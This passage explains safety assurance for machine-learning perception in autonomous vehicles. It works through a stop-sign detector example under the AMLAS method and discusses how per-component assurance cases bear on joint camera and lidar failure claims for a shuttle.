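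Their worked example is a camera system that must recognise stop signs. They derive three requirements from an analysis of the whole vehicle. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres, report a false one in less than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They translate these into a score that a training team can measure, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The detector must reach this score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. The levels they list make 1,728 combinations, so 100 images of each would come to 172,800 images.

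The example also shows how a requirement can lose its original meaning when it is restated. A car at 72 km/h covers 80 metres in 4 seconds, or 120 frames at 30 frames a second. If the detector misses six scattered frames, the car will still stop. But a detector that completely misses one sign in twenty and finds the rest in every frame also succeeds in 95% of frames. The requirement is safe only if it applies to each sign separately. A false report in 1% of frames could mean 18 imaginary stop signs a minute, which later software would have to filter out. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single score can rarely define safe performance, and they ask developers to show that 0.90 satisfies all three requirements.

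Methods such as AMLAS fit fairly well with Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to pursue the "safe use of AI" in place of "safe AI", although that advice sounds like a rejection of them. An AMLAS case depends on system engineers having already given the component the right safety requirements. The shuttle's engineers have done this, because subclaim 2 limits each channel to one miss in 100 demands. An AMLAS case for each channel would be a good way to support that subclaim, and would explain the test results as well as report them.

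Two complete AMLAS cases would not support subclaim 3, because each covers only one component and neither covers joint failures. The developer can get closer to supporting it by asking both teams to verify on the same scenes, recorded with both sensors, so that the components are tested jointly. In its data stage, AMLAS also requires each team to log how it generated its data. Comparing the two logs is an easy way to find shared suppliers, shared labellers and conditions for which neither team collected data.

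The sample case needs this much evidence because its radar brake cannot meet the safety target alone, so the learned pair must reduce the collision rate a thousandfold. When the developer retrains the camera detector, both the detector's AMLAS case and subclaim 3 need new tests, even if the lidar channel has not changed.
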